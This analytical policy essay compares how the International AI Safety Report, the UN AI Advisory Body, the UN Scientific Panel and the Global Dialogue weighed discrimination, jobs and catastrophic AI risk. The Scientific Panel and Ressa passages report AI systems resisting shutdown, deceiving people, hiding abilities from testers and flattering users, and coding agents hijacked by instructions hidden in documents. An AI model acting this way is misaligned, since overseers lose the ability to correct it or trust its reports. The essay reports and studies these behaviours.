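### Do jobs fit the definition of emerging risks better than bias?

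Bengio and colleagues kept scams, sexual images and unreliable answers, which the 2025 edition had listed as established harms alongside bias. They also state that some emerging risks have documented victims. The harm bias has already done therefore cannot explain why they treat it differently.

A better explanation is that the danger to jobs grows as frontier AI becomes more capable, while bias does not require a capable model. A model that can write a paragraph may save a journalist some time, but an agent that can research, write and publish an article may replace the journalist. A crude program can reject Black applicants as effectively as an advanced one.

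The findings of the 2025 edition make this distinction less convincing. It reported new and subtler kinds of bias in general-purpose AI, including different responses to African American English. A language model can treat someone differently because of how they write, even if they never mention their race. The 2025 edition also warned that discrimination could become harder to prove as the use of general-purpose AI spreads. The 2026 edition argued that unreliable answers are more dangerous when an agent acts without a human to catch its mistakes. Bias is also more dangerous when an agent rejects job applicants by itself.

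The stated reasons do not clearly separate bias from jobs either. The size of the harm from bias is uncertain, and so is the best way to measure it. The UN Scientific Panel can study jobs as easily as discrimination. The Bletchley Declaration supports leaving fairness and privacy to others, but the passage on frontier AI that the experts quote does not mention jobs. The definition is loose enough to include or exclude either subject, so the experts' choice depended partly on their judgement about where they could be most useful.

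### Was it right to drop bias?

There is a good practical case for the cut. The main text shrank from about 214 pages to 146, and ministers are more likely to use a shorter report. Research on discrimination already had its own conferences, while few other international bodies were reviewing the evidence on loss of control. The old section was also bound to be incomplete, because it covered only general-purpose AI and some of the best evidence of harm concerns narrow systems. A minister who read only that section could have underestimated the problem.

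The main argument against the cut is that governments and researchers may treat the report's contents as a list of what counts as safety. *Whose Safety?* cites the 2026 edition for a definition of safety that centres on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and leaves racism to the field of ethics. It argues that such a definition decides "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias". The 2026 edition is broader than this definition, as it also covers jobs, scams and autonomy. But its list of risks does omit discrimination, as do most of the safety frameworks that AI companies have published.

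*Whose Safety?* reports that two companies include discrimination in their frameworks. Nvidia's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which leads to a compulsory review by an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory results from ordinary use. Experts can therefore treat discrimination as a risk of advanced AI too.

The cut also separates problems that developers have to solve together. Companies train models on human ratings partly to make them safer, and the 2025 edition reported that this can also make them more biased. Filters that block dangerous or offensive answers can have the same effect. An expert who studies only whether a safeguard stops dangerous answers may not notice that it treats some users unfairly.

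Few people seem to have criticised the cut in print. Dobbe had complained a year earlier that the choice of risks was unexplained, and then informally reviewed the 2026 edition, which does state a principle for choosing them. There is no evidence that the British institute that provides much of the secretariat asked for the cut, and the experts had full control over the content. The timing could still arouse suspicion, because the institute had dropped bias from its own work in February 2025.

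The UN Scientific Panel had published nothing when Bengio's team pointed to it in February 2026, and its first findings came out five months later. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* indicates that those findings are not a full substitute. It argues that the Panel treats AI models as if nobody had made them, which would leave little attention for the people who label their data.

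## How did the UN advisory body put harms and catastrophe in one report?

The International AI Safety Report describes risks but does not tell governments what to do about them. The UN AI Advisory Body's 39 members could do both in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). They covered present harms and possible catastrophes together by asking who each risk might hurt. They wrote far more about weapons, human rights and unequal access to AI than about loss of control, which they treated mainly as a reason governments might one day need a stronger international agency.

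### Who sat on the body, and how they agreed

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, chose the members from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the UN (2024). The members included people known for work on catastrophic risk and others known for work on present harms. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds research on existential risk. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, studies racism and misogyny in the data used to train AI. Marietje Schaake, who had chaired the Bletchley roundtable on social harms, was one of the body's two rapporteurs.

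Large AI companies were also well represented. James Manyika of Google co-chaired the body with Carme Artigas, a former Spanish secretary of state for AI, and the members included Mira Murati of OpenAI and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft. The terms of reference called for members from governments, companies, civil society and universities, but did not mention trade unions. Most of the body's donors were governments, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Saudi Arabia, and none was an AI company.

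Members served in a personal capacity, so Murati could accept a recommendation without committing OpenAI to it. A note at the front of the final report describes the text as a "majority consensus" and explains that members need not endorse every point. A single member therefore had no veto, unlike a government negotiating a summit declaration. But the report contains no votes or dissenting opinions, so readers cannot tell who disagreed or about what. Divisions show only occasionally, as when "some" members suggest that AI trained on a person's own data could mark a turning point for human beings.

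The members consulted more than 2,000 people. They held 18 expert discussions, or "deep dives", with over 500 participants, and received more than 250 written submissions. The discussions' subjects included work, gender, children, health, human rights, and peace and security. None was specifically about loss of control, though experts may have raised it in the sessions on security or on the direction of the technology.

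### What changed after the interim report

The UN AI Advisory Body published its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), in December, less than two months after the body first met. It proposed five principles for governing AI and seven functions that international institutions might perform. The functions ranged from watching for new risks to making states and companies comply with agreed rules.

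In its final report, the advisory body replaced the functions with proposals for particular institutions and was more cautious about enforcement. In 2023 it had written that self-regulation was not enough and that states needed to enforce binding norms. The feedback was that governments would have to agree on treaties before any international body could monitor or enforce them, and that nobody had yet made the case for such powers over AI.

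The members also changed the risk chapter. The 2023 version covered bias, deepfakes, lost jobs and autonomous weapons. It also acknowledged concern about "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI" that might threaten humanity's existence, but noted that people disagreed about how to assess this threat. The 2024 chapter omits that passage, although its survey of experts still includes loss of human control. The members returned to uncontrollable AI later in the report, in a footnote on the proposed policy dialogue and in the discussion of a possible agency, but didn't explain why they had moved it.

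### Sorting risks by who might be hurt

The members thought a complete and permanent list of AI risks would be "a fool's errand", because the technology and its uses change quickly. They wanted policymakers to ask who is at risk, where, and who should be accountable. The International AI Safety Report instead sorts risks by cause, such as malicious use or malfunction.

The UN AI Advisory Body divided the risks into four groups. The table picks out some examples from each.

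| Who or what is vulnerable | Harms that already occur | Possible large-scale dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Surveillance, predictive policing, unfair access to jobs and housing | Autonomous weapons; AI used with chemical, biological or nuclear systems |
| Politics and society | Discrimination, deepfakes, loss of trust in institutions | Terrorism, escalating conflict |
| Economy | Unequal opportunities, dependence on a few suppliers | Failure of financial systems or critical infrastructure |
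| Environment | Heavy use of energy, water and minerals | None listed |

Suppose a city uses software to decide which families get public housing first, and the software gives migrants low scores because their records are incomplete. An engineer who starts with the technology will look for the missing data and retrain the model. An official who starts with the migrant families will ask questions that a more accurate model would not settle, such as whether the families know that a computer scored them, whether they can correct their records in their own language, and whether the city or the software vendor owes them a home if a score was wrong.

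The approach can also help with a catastrophe. Suppose terrorists use a chatbot to help make a dangerous virus. The chatbot's developer can test it and block dangerous answers. Officials who start with the people at risk will also think about crowded cities with few hospital beds and countries that would receive vaccines last. The governments of those countries probably have no power over the developer, so they need disease monitoring and medical supplies as well as safer chatbots.

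A list of vulnerable groups helps much less with loss of control. If an AI system could threaten everyone, the list would not narrow the problem, whereas understanding how the system works might. This may be why loss of control is missing from all four groups. The members also did not rank the risks by likelihood or number of victims, so a minister who can afford only one programme gets little help choosing it.

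Children were the only vulnerable group the advisory body examined in detail. The measures it reported from its consultations included compulsory assessments of how an AI system affects children, strict protection of privacy, and no experiments with AI on children.

### The AI Risk Global Pulse Check

Between 13 and 25 May 2024, the Secretary-General's technology office surveyed 348 experts from 68 countries to find out what they feared. Half came from the UN's Western group, which covers Western Europe and countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia. The office invited its own contacts and the advisory body's, then added people the first respondents recommended.

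The experts rated how concerned they were that harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months, first in general and then in 14 specific areas. On the general question, 71% were concerned or very concerned. The table shows the corresponding percentages for ten of the areas.

| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| False or misleading information | 78% |
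| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups | 72% |
| Discrimination | 67% |
| Use by states to harm individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |
| Damage to the environment | 55% |
| Harm to workers | 52% |
| AI systems acting in unintended ways, including loss of control | 42% |
| Unintended interactions between AI systems, such as a market crash | 38% |

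Experts from outside the Western group were more concerned about loss of control than those in it, with average ratings of 3.28 and 2.95 on a scale from 1 to 5. This was one of the widest regional gaps in the survey. Women were more concerned than men about every area, with especially large gaps on human rights violations and discrimination.

The 18-month limit favoured present harms. An expert who feared a disaster in 2035 could honestly report little concern about loss of control before the end of 2025. The question also left respondents to decide how to weigh a likely small harm against an unlikely enormous one. The later survey by Saeri and colleagues, which looked five years ahead, is a better guide to catastrophic risk. The Pulse Check is more useful as evidence of what a diverse group of experts thought urgent in 2024, and they clearly did not think harm was remote.

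They also expected AI to move quickly. Some 74% thought technical progress would speed up over the 18 months, and 89% expected faster adoption.

### What the members wrote about four dangers

The members said that nobody understands AI well enough to fully control its outputs or predict how it will develop. They acknowledged that some of the people they consulted feared extinction, and cited the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in a footnote. But they did not estimate how likely extinction was, and chose to focus on near-term risks and opportunities. They made their strongest suggestion in another footnote, that governments and others could debate a ban on developing AI that nobody can contain or control.

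The members were much firmer on autonomous weapons. They wrote that "kill decisions should not be automated through AI", and wanted clear red lines around unlawful uses, including relying on AI to select and attack targets by itself. They reported that 120 states supported a new treaty on autonomous weapons. They urged governments to act on the Secretary-General's call to finish negotiating one by 2026. They also wanted controls to keep powerful AI away from criminals and terrorists. None of this became one of their seven recommendations, and they proposed that the UN's new AI office focus on civilian uses.

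The members described bias as an increasingly well-documented problem and listed unfair treatment of groups among the risks to society. They linked some of it to missing data, since systems trained on a few languages and cultures can work badly for everyone else. They also complained that people harmed by AI rarely had a remedy, but they did not design one, such as a complaints body or a right to compensation.

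Most of the report's discussion of work is in a box on AI's economic opportunities. The members cited research, including some by the International Labour Organization, suggesting that AI would help more workers than it displaced in the foreseeable future. They warned that women might face a higher risk of losing their jobs in some sectors, and that poorer countries were less prepared to benefit. They wanted training, talks between employers and workers, protection of labour rights, and decent conditions for people who label data or moderate content. They did not discuss software that monitors or dismisses workers.

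### The 118 countries left out

Before making recommendations, the UN AI Advisory Body checked which countries had joined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. These were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's treaty, declarations by the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI, the Bletchley Declaration, and the Seoul ministerial statement. Only seven of the UN's 193 member states had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States. Another 118 had joined none, including 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group.

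The seven countries in the first figure are the members of the G7, and no other state could have joined the G7's declaration, so that figure is less striking than it looks. The second figure is better evidence of exclusion, because even one invitation would have taken a country off the list.

The members thought that exclusion also affected what the initiatives discussed. They gave five examples of subjects that mattered to some regions but rarely reached the main agendas: discrimination against marginalised groups, AI in armed conflict, access to computing power, help for countries to develop their own AI capacity, and the governance of training data. On this view, inviting more countries would alone bring more attention to present harms. New Delhi is a counterexample, because far more governments endorsed the declaration there, and it left out discrimination.

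### The seven recommendations

1. **A scientific panel.** Independent experts would publish a yearly report on what AI can do, its opportunities and its risks, with extra reports when new dangers appeared. They would also write quarterly digests on how AI could support development. The panel could serve all three agendas.
2. **A policy dialogue.** Governments, companies and civil society would meet twice a year, perhaps once mainly on opportunities and once mainly on risks. They would compare ways of governing AI that protect human rights, and could report serious incidents that a state had been unable to handle. This could also serve all three agendas.
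3. **A standards exchange.** By mid-2024 the main international standards organisations had issued 117 AI standards, but had no agreed definitions of "fairness", "safety" or "transparency". The exchange would keep a register of definitions and find gaps. It could help an auditor testing for bias as well as one testing for dangerous abilities.
4. **A capacity development network.** Linked centres would train officials and researchers and share computing power and data. This mainly serves the growth and access agenda, although officials would also learn to protect human rights.
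5. **A global fund for AI.** The fund would help countries that could not otherwise afford computing power, data and models. The members put the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated services, which was less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023. Some of the money could pay for safety tests, but the main purpose is access.
6. **A global AI data framework.** Countries would agree on principles for using training data and on ways to record where it came from. This would help small developers obtain data and could also protect privacy and reduce bias, so it serves both access and the present-harm agenda. It would not create new legal rights over data.
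7. **An AI office.** A small team reporting to the Secretary-General would support the other six proposals and coordinate the UN's work. It has no agenda of its own.

None of the seven recommendations is mainly about preventing a catastrophe or helping people AI has already harmed. They also place no legal duty on companies, although the members argued elsewhere in the report that dealing with deepfakes required binding commitments as well as voluntary ones.

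### Why the members did not propose an agency

The terms of reference invited the members to consider a new international agency for AI. Guterres had been a prominent supporter of a global body to govern existential risks, according to Brookings' *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*. The members nevertheless chose not to recommend an agency for the time being. They found that nobody had yet made the case for one with powers to monitor and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation.

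The members also doubted that the usual model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, would suit AI. Its inspectors deal with specific materials, many of which governments control, and with weapons that are expensive to build and hard to hide. AI has too many uses to give inspectors such a clear target, and the members expected AI weapons to be cheaper and easier to conceal.

The advisory body did describe when governments might need to reconsider whether to create an agency. Possible triggers included the prospect of uncontrollable AI, systems that nobody could trace to a responsible person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence", which it said did not exist in 2024. An agency could then set safety standards, investigate incidents, check that states met their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. It could also monitor AI systems that might cause grave breaches of human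 rights, so its work would extend beyond catastrophic risk.

The members saw the weakness in this plan and warned that if governments wait for a threat to emerge, "any response will come too late". They suggested that the scientific panel keep watch in the meantime, but did not say who would decide that a trigger had been met. Their historical example is also discouraging, because states began to limit chemical weapons in 1899 and did not agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention until 1993. If AI develops within years, governments would have to start negotiating long before the danger was obvious.

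### Criticism from both sides

When the interim report came out, Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* outlined how the UN could build new institutions, adapt existing ones, offer models for countries to copy, or simply be "a kind of global scold". Some of the civil society and international organisations the members consulted wanted a new body with "muscle and teeth". People across several sectors also wanted someone to answer for discriminatory AI and provide a remedy.

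The members responded by putting human rights at the centre of all seven recommendations. Every group they consulted had most strongly supported the one of their five principles that based AI governance on the UN Charter and human rights law. They added the data framework partly because critics had told them that the interim report included too little about how companies obtain and conceal training data. These changes improved the text, but a claimant who wants a wrong decision reversed still depends on national law.

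People worried about catastrophe kept asking for the kind of institution the advisory body had postponed. dw2blog (2025) quotes a report that urged the General Assembly to act on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The report warned that, without binding international rules, the race to build AGI was raising the risk of accidents, weaponisation and "existential failures". Fair Observer's *The UN's New AI Panel* supported an agency dedicated to AGI and an emergency session of the Assembly. Neither was a direct reply to the advisory body, which had already proposed a light structure at first and stronger powers if the risks grew.

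The two groups of critics wanted different things from the UN, but both wanted it to have more power to compel compliance. The members' best defence is that governments would have rejected a stronger proposal, and the agreement that followed suggests this is true.

### What the Global Digital Compact took up

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the advisory body released its final report. The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025) says the body's seven recommendations "provided inspiration" for the Compact. Governments had already been negotiating it for months, so much of the body's influence probably came from its interim report and its members' briefings.

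| Recommendation | Result in the Compact |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Accepted; the General Assembly set its terms in 2025 |
| Policy dialogue | Accepted; it now meets once a year instead of twice |
| Standards exchange | Not created; governments called on standards organisations to work together |
| Capacity development network | Not created as proposed; governments promised partnerships on training and access |
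| Global fund | Not created; governments asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options |
| Data framework | Not created; governments asked for a UN working group on data governance in general |
| AI office | Broadened; governments asked for a proposal for an office covering digital technology as a whole |

The Compact also commits governments to promote transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI, which matters to both agendas. But it does not provide for an international agency or for the triggers that might lead to one. Governments accepted only two proposals outright, one for studying AI and one for discussing it. They reduced the fund, which would have cost the most, to a request for ideas about voluntary contributions.

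## What have the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue done with both agendas?

The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, which both came from the advisory body's proposals, started work in 2026. The Panel's first report covers loss of control and many present harms, but has little on discrimination by employers or public offices. At the first Dialogue, access to AI was the only subject most governments had in common.

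### What the General Assembly asked for

In Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly asked the Panel to assess AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts", which is broad enough for all three agendas. It gave the Dialogue a narrower purpose. Governments were to discuss how AI could contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030 on poverty, health and other subjects, and how to close digital divides. The Assembly listed seven topics:

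1. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
2. Gaps in countries' capacity to use and develop AI.
3. AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications.
4. Compatibility between different approaches to governance.
5. Human rights.
6. Transparency, accountability and human oversight.
7. Open-source software, open data and open models.

The first topic could include loss of control and the fifth could include discrimination, but the resolution mentions neither by name.

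The main blocs wanted different things from the two bodies from the start. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* summarises the speeches at the resolution's adoption in August 2025. Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, Iraq's delegate said the group had been flexible in the negotiations but still considered capacity-building a core priority. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, emphasised the Panel's scientific independence and AI's effects on human rights.

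Neither body received its own budget. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support them from existing resources and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public.

### How the UN chose 40 experts

Candidates applied through an open call. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 of them to the General Assembly for a final decision. The Assembly wanted experts in AI and related fields, with a balance of regions and of men and women. It allowed no more than two members with the same nationality or employer, and no UN staff. Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their judgement, and members must keep doing so.

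The panel's members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each. At the report's launch, co-chair Maria Ressa described them as physicists, doctors, economists and computer scientists, plus a philosopher and a journalist. The rules reserve no place for workers or for people AI has harmed. This omission is easier to defend in a scientific body than at a summit, because the members assess evidence and do not negotiate on anyone's behalf, but they still choose which harms to study first.

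In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed all 40 members of the Scientific Panel in a single vote, by 117 to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to the Inquirer.

The American delegate, who had asked for the recorded vote, called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

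The objection overstates the Panel's powers, since its members cannot make or even recommend regulations. Human rights, which the delegate counted among the UN's core missions, are also one of the Dialogue's seven topics. The American position had hardened quickly. The resolution passed without a vote in August 2025, but a month later the United States was the only country to push back at the Dialogue's launch in New York, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

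Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate said the nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. The UN's account gives no reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention. None of the recorded objections concerned how much attention the Panel would pay to catastrophic risk.

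### What Bengio and Ressa stressed

The Assembly required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, who runs the news site Rappler and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Bengio is best known in this debate for his warnings about loss of control, and Ressa for her work on how online falsehoods damage democracy.

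Ressa spoke first at the launch on 1 July 2026, according to the UN transcript. She said that AI's progress was accelerating, that power over it was concentrating in a few companies and countries, and that nobody could promise to control the most advanced systems. She then turned to what she called her life's subject, a society that runs on poisoned information. She described how lies had destroyed reputations in the Philippines, and said generative AI made the same methods faster, cheaper and more personal.

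Bengio said that AI progress might stall within a month or continue at its exponential pace, and that societies were unprepared for the second possibility. He was especially worried that companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI, which could speed up progress further. He did not claim to know whether this would happen, but wanted governments to make decisions that would be sound either way.

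Bengio and Ressa each also raised the other's concerns. Bengio talked about human rights, disinformation, and the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that do not. Ressa told reporters that AI systems had deceived people and resisted shutdown in laboratory tests, and in a United Nations (2026) press release she wrote of risks "to societies, to security, and to our species". This goes beyond the "compartmentalised coexistence" that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe, in which each side presents only its own concern.

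### How much space each subject received

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March, and Ressa said its members wrote the *Preliminary Report* in about a month and a half. The report sorts its findings into seven domains, which together take up 18 of its 58 pages. The table rounds page counts to the nearest half page.

| Domain | Pages | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | 4 | Fast progress, and the difficulty of testing and overseeing AI |
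| Science, health, education and agriculture | 2 | Benefits, and what countries need to obtain them |
| Economic implications | 1½ | Productivity, jobs and who gains |
| Security, systems and environment | 2½ | Cyberattacks, loss of control, energy and water |
| Human rights, information and democracy | 3 | Manipulation, surveillance and deepfakes |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | 2½ | Neglected languages, children and chatbot companions |
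| Management, governance and reliability | 2½ | Weak testing and scattered rules |

The human rights chapter is slightly longer than the security chapter, and the culture chapter is about the same length. But page counts are only a rough guide, because 13 earlier pages discuss many of the same subjects, including AI agents and human rights.

The members acknowledged that they had not tried to cover every risk. Their focus on general-purpose AI again leaves out much of the older, narrower software that employers and public offices use.

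### Loss of control and misuse

AI agents are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. The Panel's members concluded that the risk of losing control of them grows significantly as people give them more freedom. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising tests, so a model might hide a dangerous ability from testers. No known method guarantees that an agent will follow its instructions.

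AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. The Panel's members noted that some forecasters expect this to speed up AI's progress. They thought it would also make loss of control more likely, because a system that can outsmart people may be harder to control. They warned that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was.

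Their best evidence on misuse concerns cyberattacks. One example is Anthropic's Mythos model, which can find software flaws for attackers or defenders. In tests, an advanced model found a 27-year-old flaw that would have let a stranger crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Developers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with help from such models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Attackers have also tricked widely used coding agents into running harmful commands, in up to 84% of attempts, by hiding instructions in documents the agents read.

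The Scientific Panel gave biological weapons, the most familiar example of catastrophic misuse, one short paragraph and a few passing mentions. It reported that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make a dangerous biological agent. But it listed the size of the danger, and the conditions in which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, among the questions science cannot yet answer. The Panel also interpreted the Assembly's exclusion of military AI as ruling out chemical and biological risks with a military side.

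### Discrimination and rights

The preliminary report covers discrimination briefly. It states that evidence is growing that badly designed or tested AI can contribute to unjust outcomes, that discrimination is illegal in most countries, and that the victims are often women, children and racial minorities. It does not discuss software that ranks job applicants, stops welfare payments or predicts crime, which were some of the critics' main examples at Bletchley and New Delhi.

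The gap matters because the International AI Safety Report dropped its section on bias in 2026, partly to complement broader assessments such as the UN panel's. A minister who read both 2026 reports would learn a lot about AI agents that deceive their testers but very little about biased hiring programs.

The Panel's members wrote more about remedies than about how discrimination happens. They found that many systems that make decisions about people are too opaque, which makes it hard to hold anyone legally responsible and keeps victims from getting justice. They thought governments and companies could use existing human rights tools, such as assessing a system's effects on rights throughout its life. They cited a study of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities as evidence that such assessments are practical.

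The members described other present harms in much more detail. In eleven countries of the Global South, an estimated 1.2 million children have had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned a sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides, an error that could endanger a patient's life. They also covered surveillance, manipulated elections, and lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to suicides.

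### Work

The members could not reach a clear conclusion about jobs. Like the International AI Safety Report, they cited evidence of a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and of almost no effect in Denmark. They thought the difference showed that a country's institutions can change how AI affects workers. That is plausible, but the studies also looked at different groups of workers, so institutions may not explain the whole difference.

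They also warned against "AI washing", or false and exaggerated claims about AI, particularly when companies blame it for layoffs. A company that would have cut jobs anyway may blame AI to seem modern, so counting such announcements would overstate the number of jobs lost to AI.

Forecasts of AI's economic effects vary widely. Some economists expect AI to add less than 1% to productivity over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold. But once AI does more than about 80% of tasks in that scenario, wages fall sharply and workers' share of income drops from 60% towards zero. Almost all the evidence comes from rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, although two-thirds of the world's workers live elsewhere.

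The Panel's report does not cover software that assigns shifts, monitors staff or dismisses them. It mentions the people who label data for AI companies only indirectly, in a call for more research on the global supply chain. Unions had been asking for attention to the use of AI to manage workers since before the Bletchley summit, but the Panel's discussion of work is mainly about how many jobs there will be and who will profit.

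### Where the Panel connected the two agendas

In the security chapter, the members named bias, deception, sycophancy and loss of control as prominent failures of "alignment", meaning cases where an AI system's behaviour departs from human goals and values. This puts bias, a present harm, in the same category as loss of control, a catastrophic risk. But the members did not explain what the two have in common or whether a remedy for one would help with the other, and they discussed discrimination in other chapters.

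They connected the two agendas much better through language. Models give unsafe answers more often in languages with little training data than in English. Suppose a chatbot refuses to help write a fraudulent message in English but helps in Swahili. Swahili speakers, who already get a worse product, are then also less protected from criminals who use the chatbot. The members give the example of a scam in East Africa that uses local languages and mobile money, which safeguards designed elsewhere may miss. Testing models properly in more languages would reduce both problems.

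Sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with and flattering its user, also links present harms to catastrophic risk. People prefer answers that agree with them, so companies that train models to please users can end up with chatbots that encourage delusions or suicidal thoughts. The members treated sycophancy as an alignment failure that has already hurt people and that hostile users can exploit. Sycophancy shows that a system can pursue the wrong goal, such as keeping someone talking, long before it is powerful enough to escape control.

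They also found that a lack of independent information hinders work on both agendas. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and decide which results to share. National statisticians need data from AI developers to measure AI's effects on jobs and wages. At the launch, Ressa wanted independent evaluators and official statisticians to have access that protects users' privacy.

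The members discussed at least one real conflict between the agendas. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, people in poorer countries can adapt it to their languages and keep sensitive data in their own countries. But users can remove its safeguards, and the company cannot withdraw the model later. The members set out these advantages and dangers in a table and called for work on the gap in security between open and closed models. They did not decide when a model becomes too dangerous to publish, and their mandate did not allow them to tell governments where to set that limit.

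### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the Panel's report came out. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary on an international law blog. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) gives lower figures: more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. By either count, far more countries attended than at Bletchley. António Guterres told the opening session that AI was an experiment on society "without a plan, and without consent", as quoted in United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026).

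El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the meeting. They grouped the discussions under four themes broad enough to cover every agenda: AI's opportunities and effects, gaps in access and capacity, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights.

The co-chairs had also collected more than 1,500 written submissions since January. Governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups, including companies, universities and civil society, put safety first, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue* (2026). "Safety" could mean protection from biased software or from catastrophe, and it is unclear which these groups meant. Still, the split suggests that the emphasis on access came mainly from governments.

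### What the main powers and blocs wanted

Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, whose statement described AI as "first and foremost, a development issue" (Group of 77, 2026). The group wanted technology transfer and permanent, voluntarily financed support for universities, regulators and research centres. It proposed judging the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure and money.

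Roberto Viola of the European Commission spoke for the EU. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) bases AI policy on international human rights law and gives particular attention to children. Viola also said that frontier AI had gained abilities unimaginable only months or weeks earlier, and that attackers could use AI to look for weaknesses in power grids. He wanted countries to share information quickly and prepare together.

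In the session on access, China's ambassador, Jia Guide, called for capacity-building through the UN and for every country's right to choose AI products without having to take sides, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). The ministry's summary mentions neither human rights nor catastrophic risk, but it covers only his remarks on access, so China may have raised them elsewhere in Geneva.

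The United States has stated its position most clearly elsewhere. In June, Jacob Helberg of the State Department said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", though he was open to coordinating with allies on certain national security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The American government was therefore willing to discuss some catastrophic risks with other countries, but preferred to do so outside a UN body.

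| | Rights and discrimination | Catastrophic risk | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 77 and China | Safeguards against bias and discrimination are "essential"; no mention of human rights | No mention, apart from general support for safe AI and human oversight | Main subject; wants financing, training and technology transfer |
| European Union | Human rights law and children; no mention of bias or discrimination | Fast progress in frontier AI and attacks on power grids; no mention of loss of control | Benefits should reach everyone; offers to share its experience |
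| China, in the session on access | No mention | No mention | Capacity-building and free choice of products |
| United States, before the Dialogue | Human rights are a core mission of the UN | Open to coordinating with allies on security threats | Finance for exports of American AI |

*Dialogue as Governance* found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, and no reference to human rights in those of Türkiye, Japan or a group of countries that promotes capacity-building. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their approach on human rights law. Universal access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, was the only recurring theme that might lead to commitments. The statements contained very little about which forum should stop AI from becoming a danger to peace or security.

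Uruguay referred to human rights law in its own statement but not in the one it delivered for the Group of 77 and China. A large bloc's statement can include only what all its members accept, so the omission does not show that every developing country is indifferent to human rights. A statement can also cover a concern without naming it. The Group of 77 wanted safeguards against discrimination but did not call it a human rights issue, while the EU talked about human rights and never mentioned discrimination. A woman denied a loan by biased software could find some support in either statement, but neither bloc proposed a way for her to challenge the decision.

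Other governments did press for rights. The Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 states, wanted AI governance based on international human rights law and warned of threats to privacy and free expression, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

### What came out of Geneva

The meeting's only official result was a summary by the co-chairs. CADE lists its recurring themes as closing gaps between countries, building capacity and infrastructure, protecting human rights and children, and international cooperation. The summary thus included human rights, although several large statements did not mention them. The co-chairs also stressed that countries need the capacity to develop and govern AI as well as to use it. The summary is not binding, and governments at the meeting did not create a fund or a new duty for companies.

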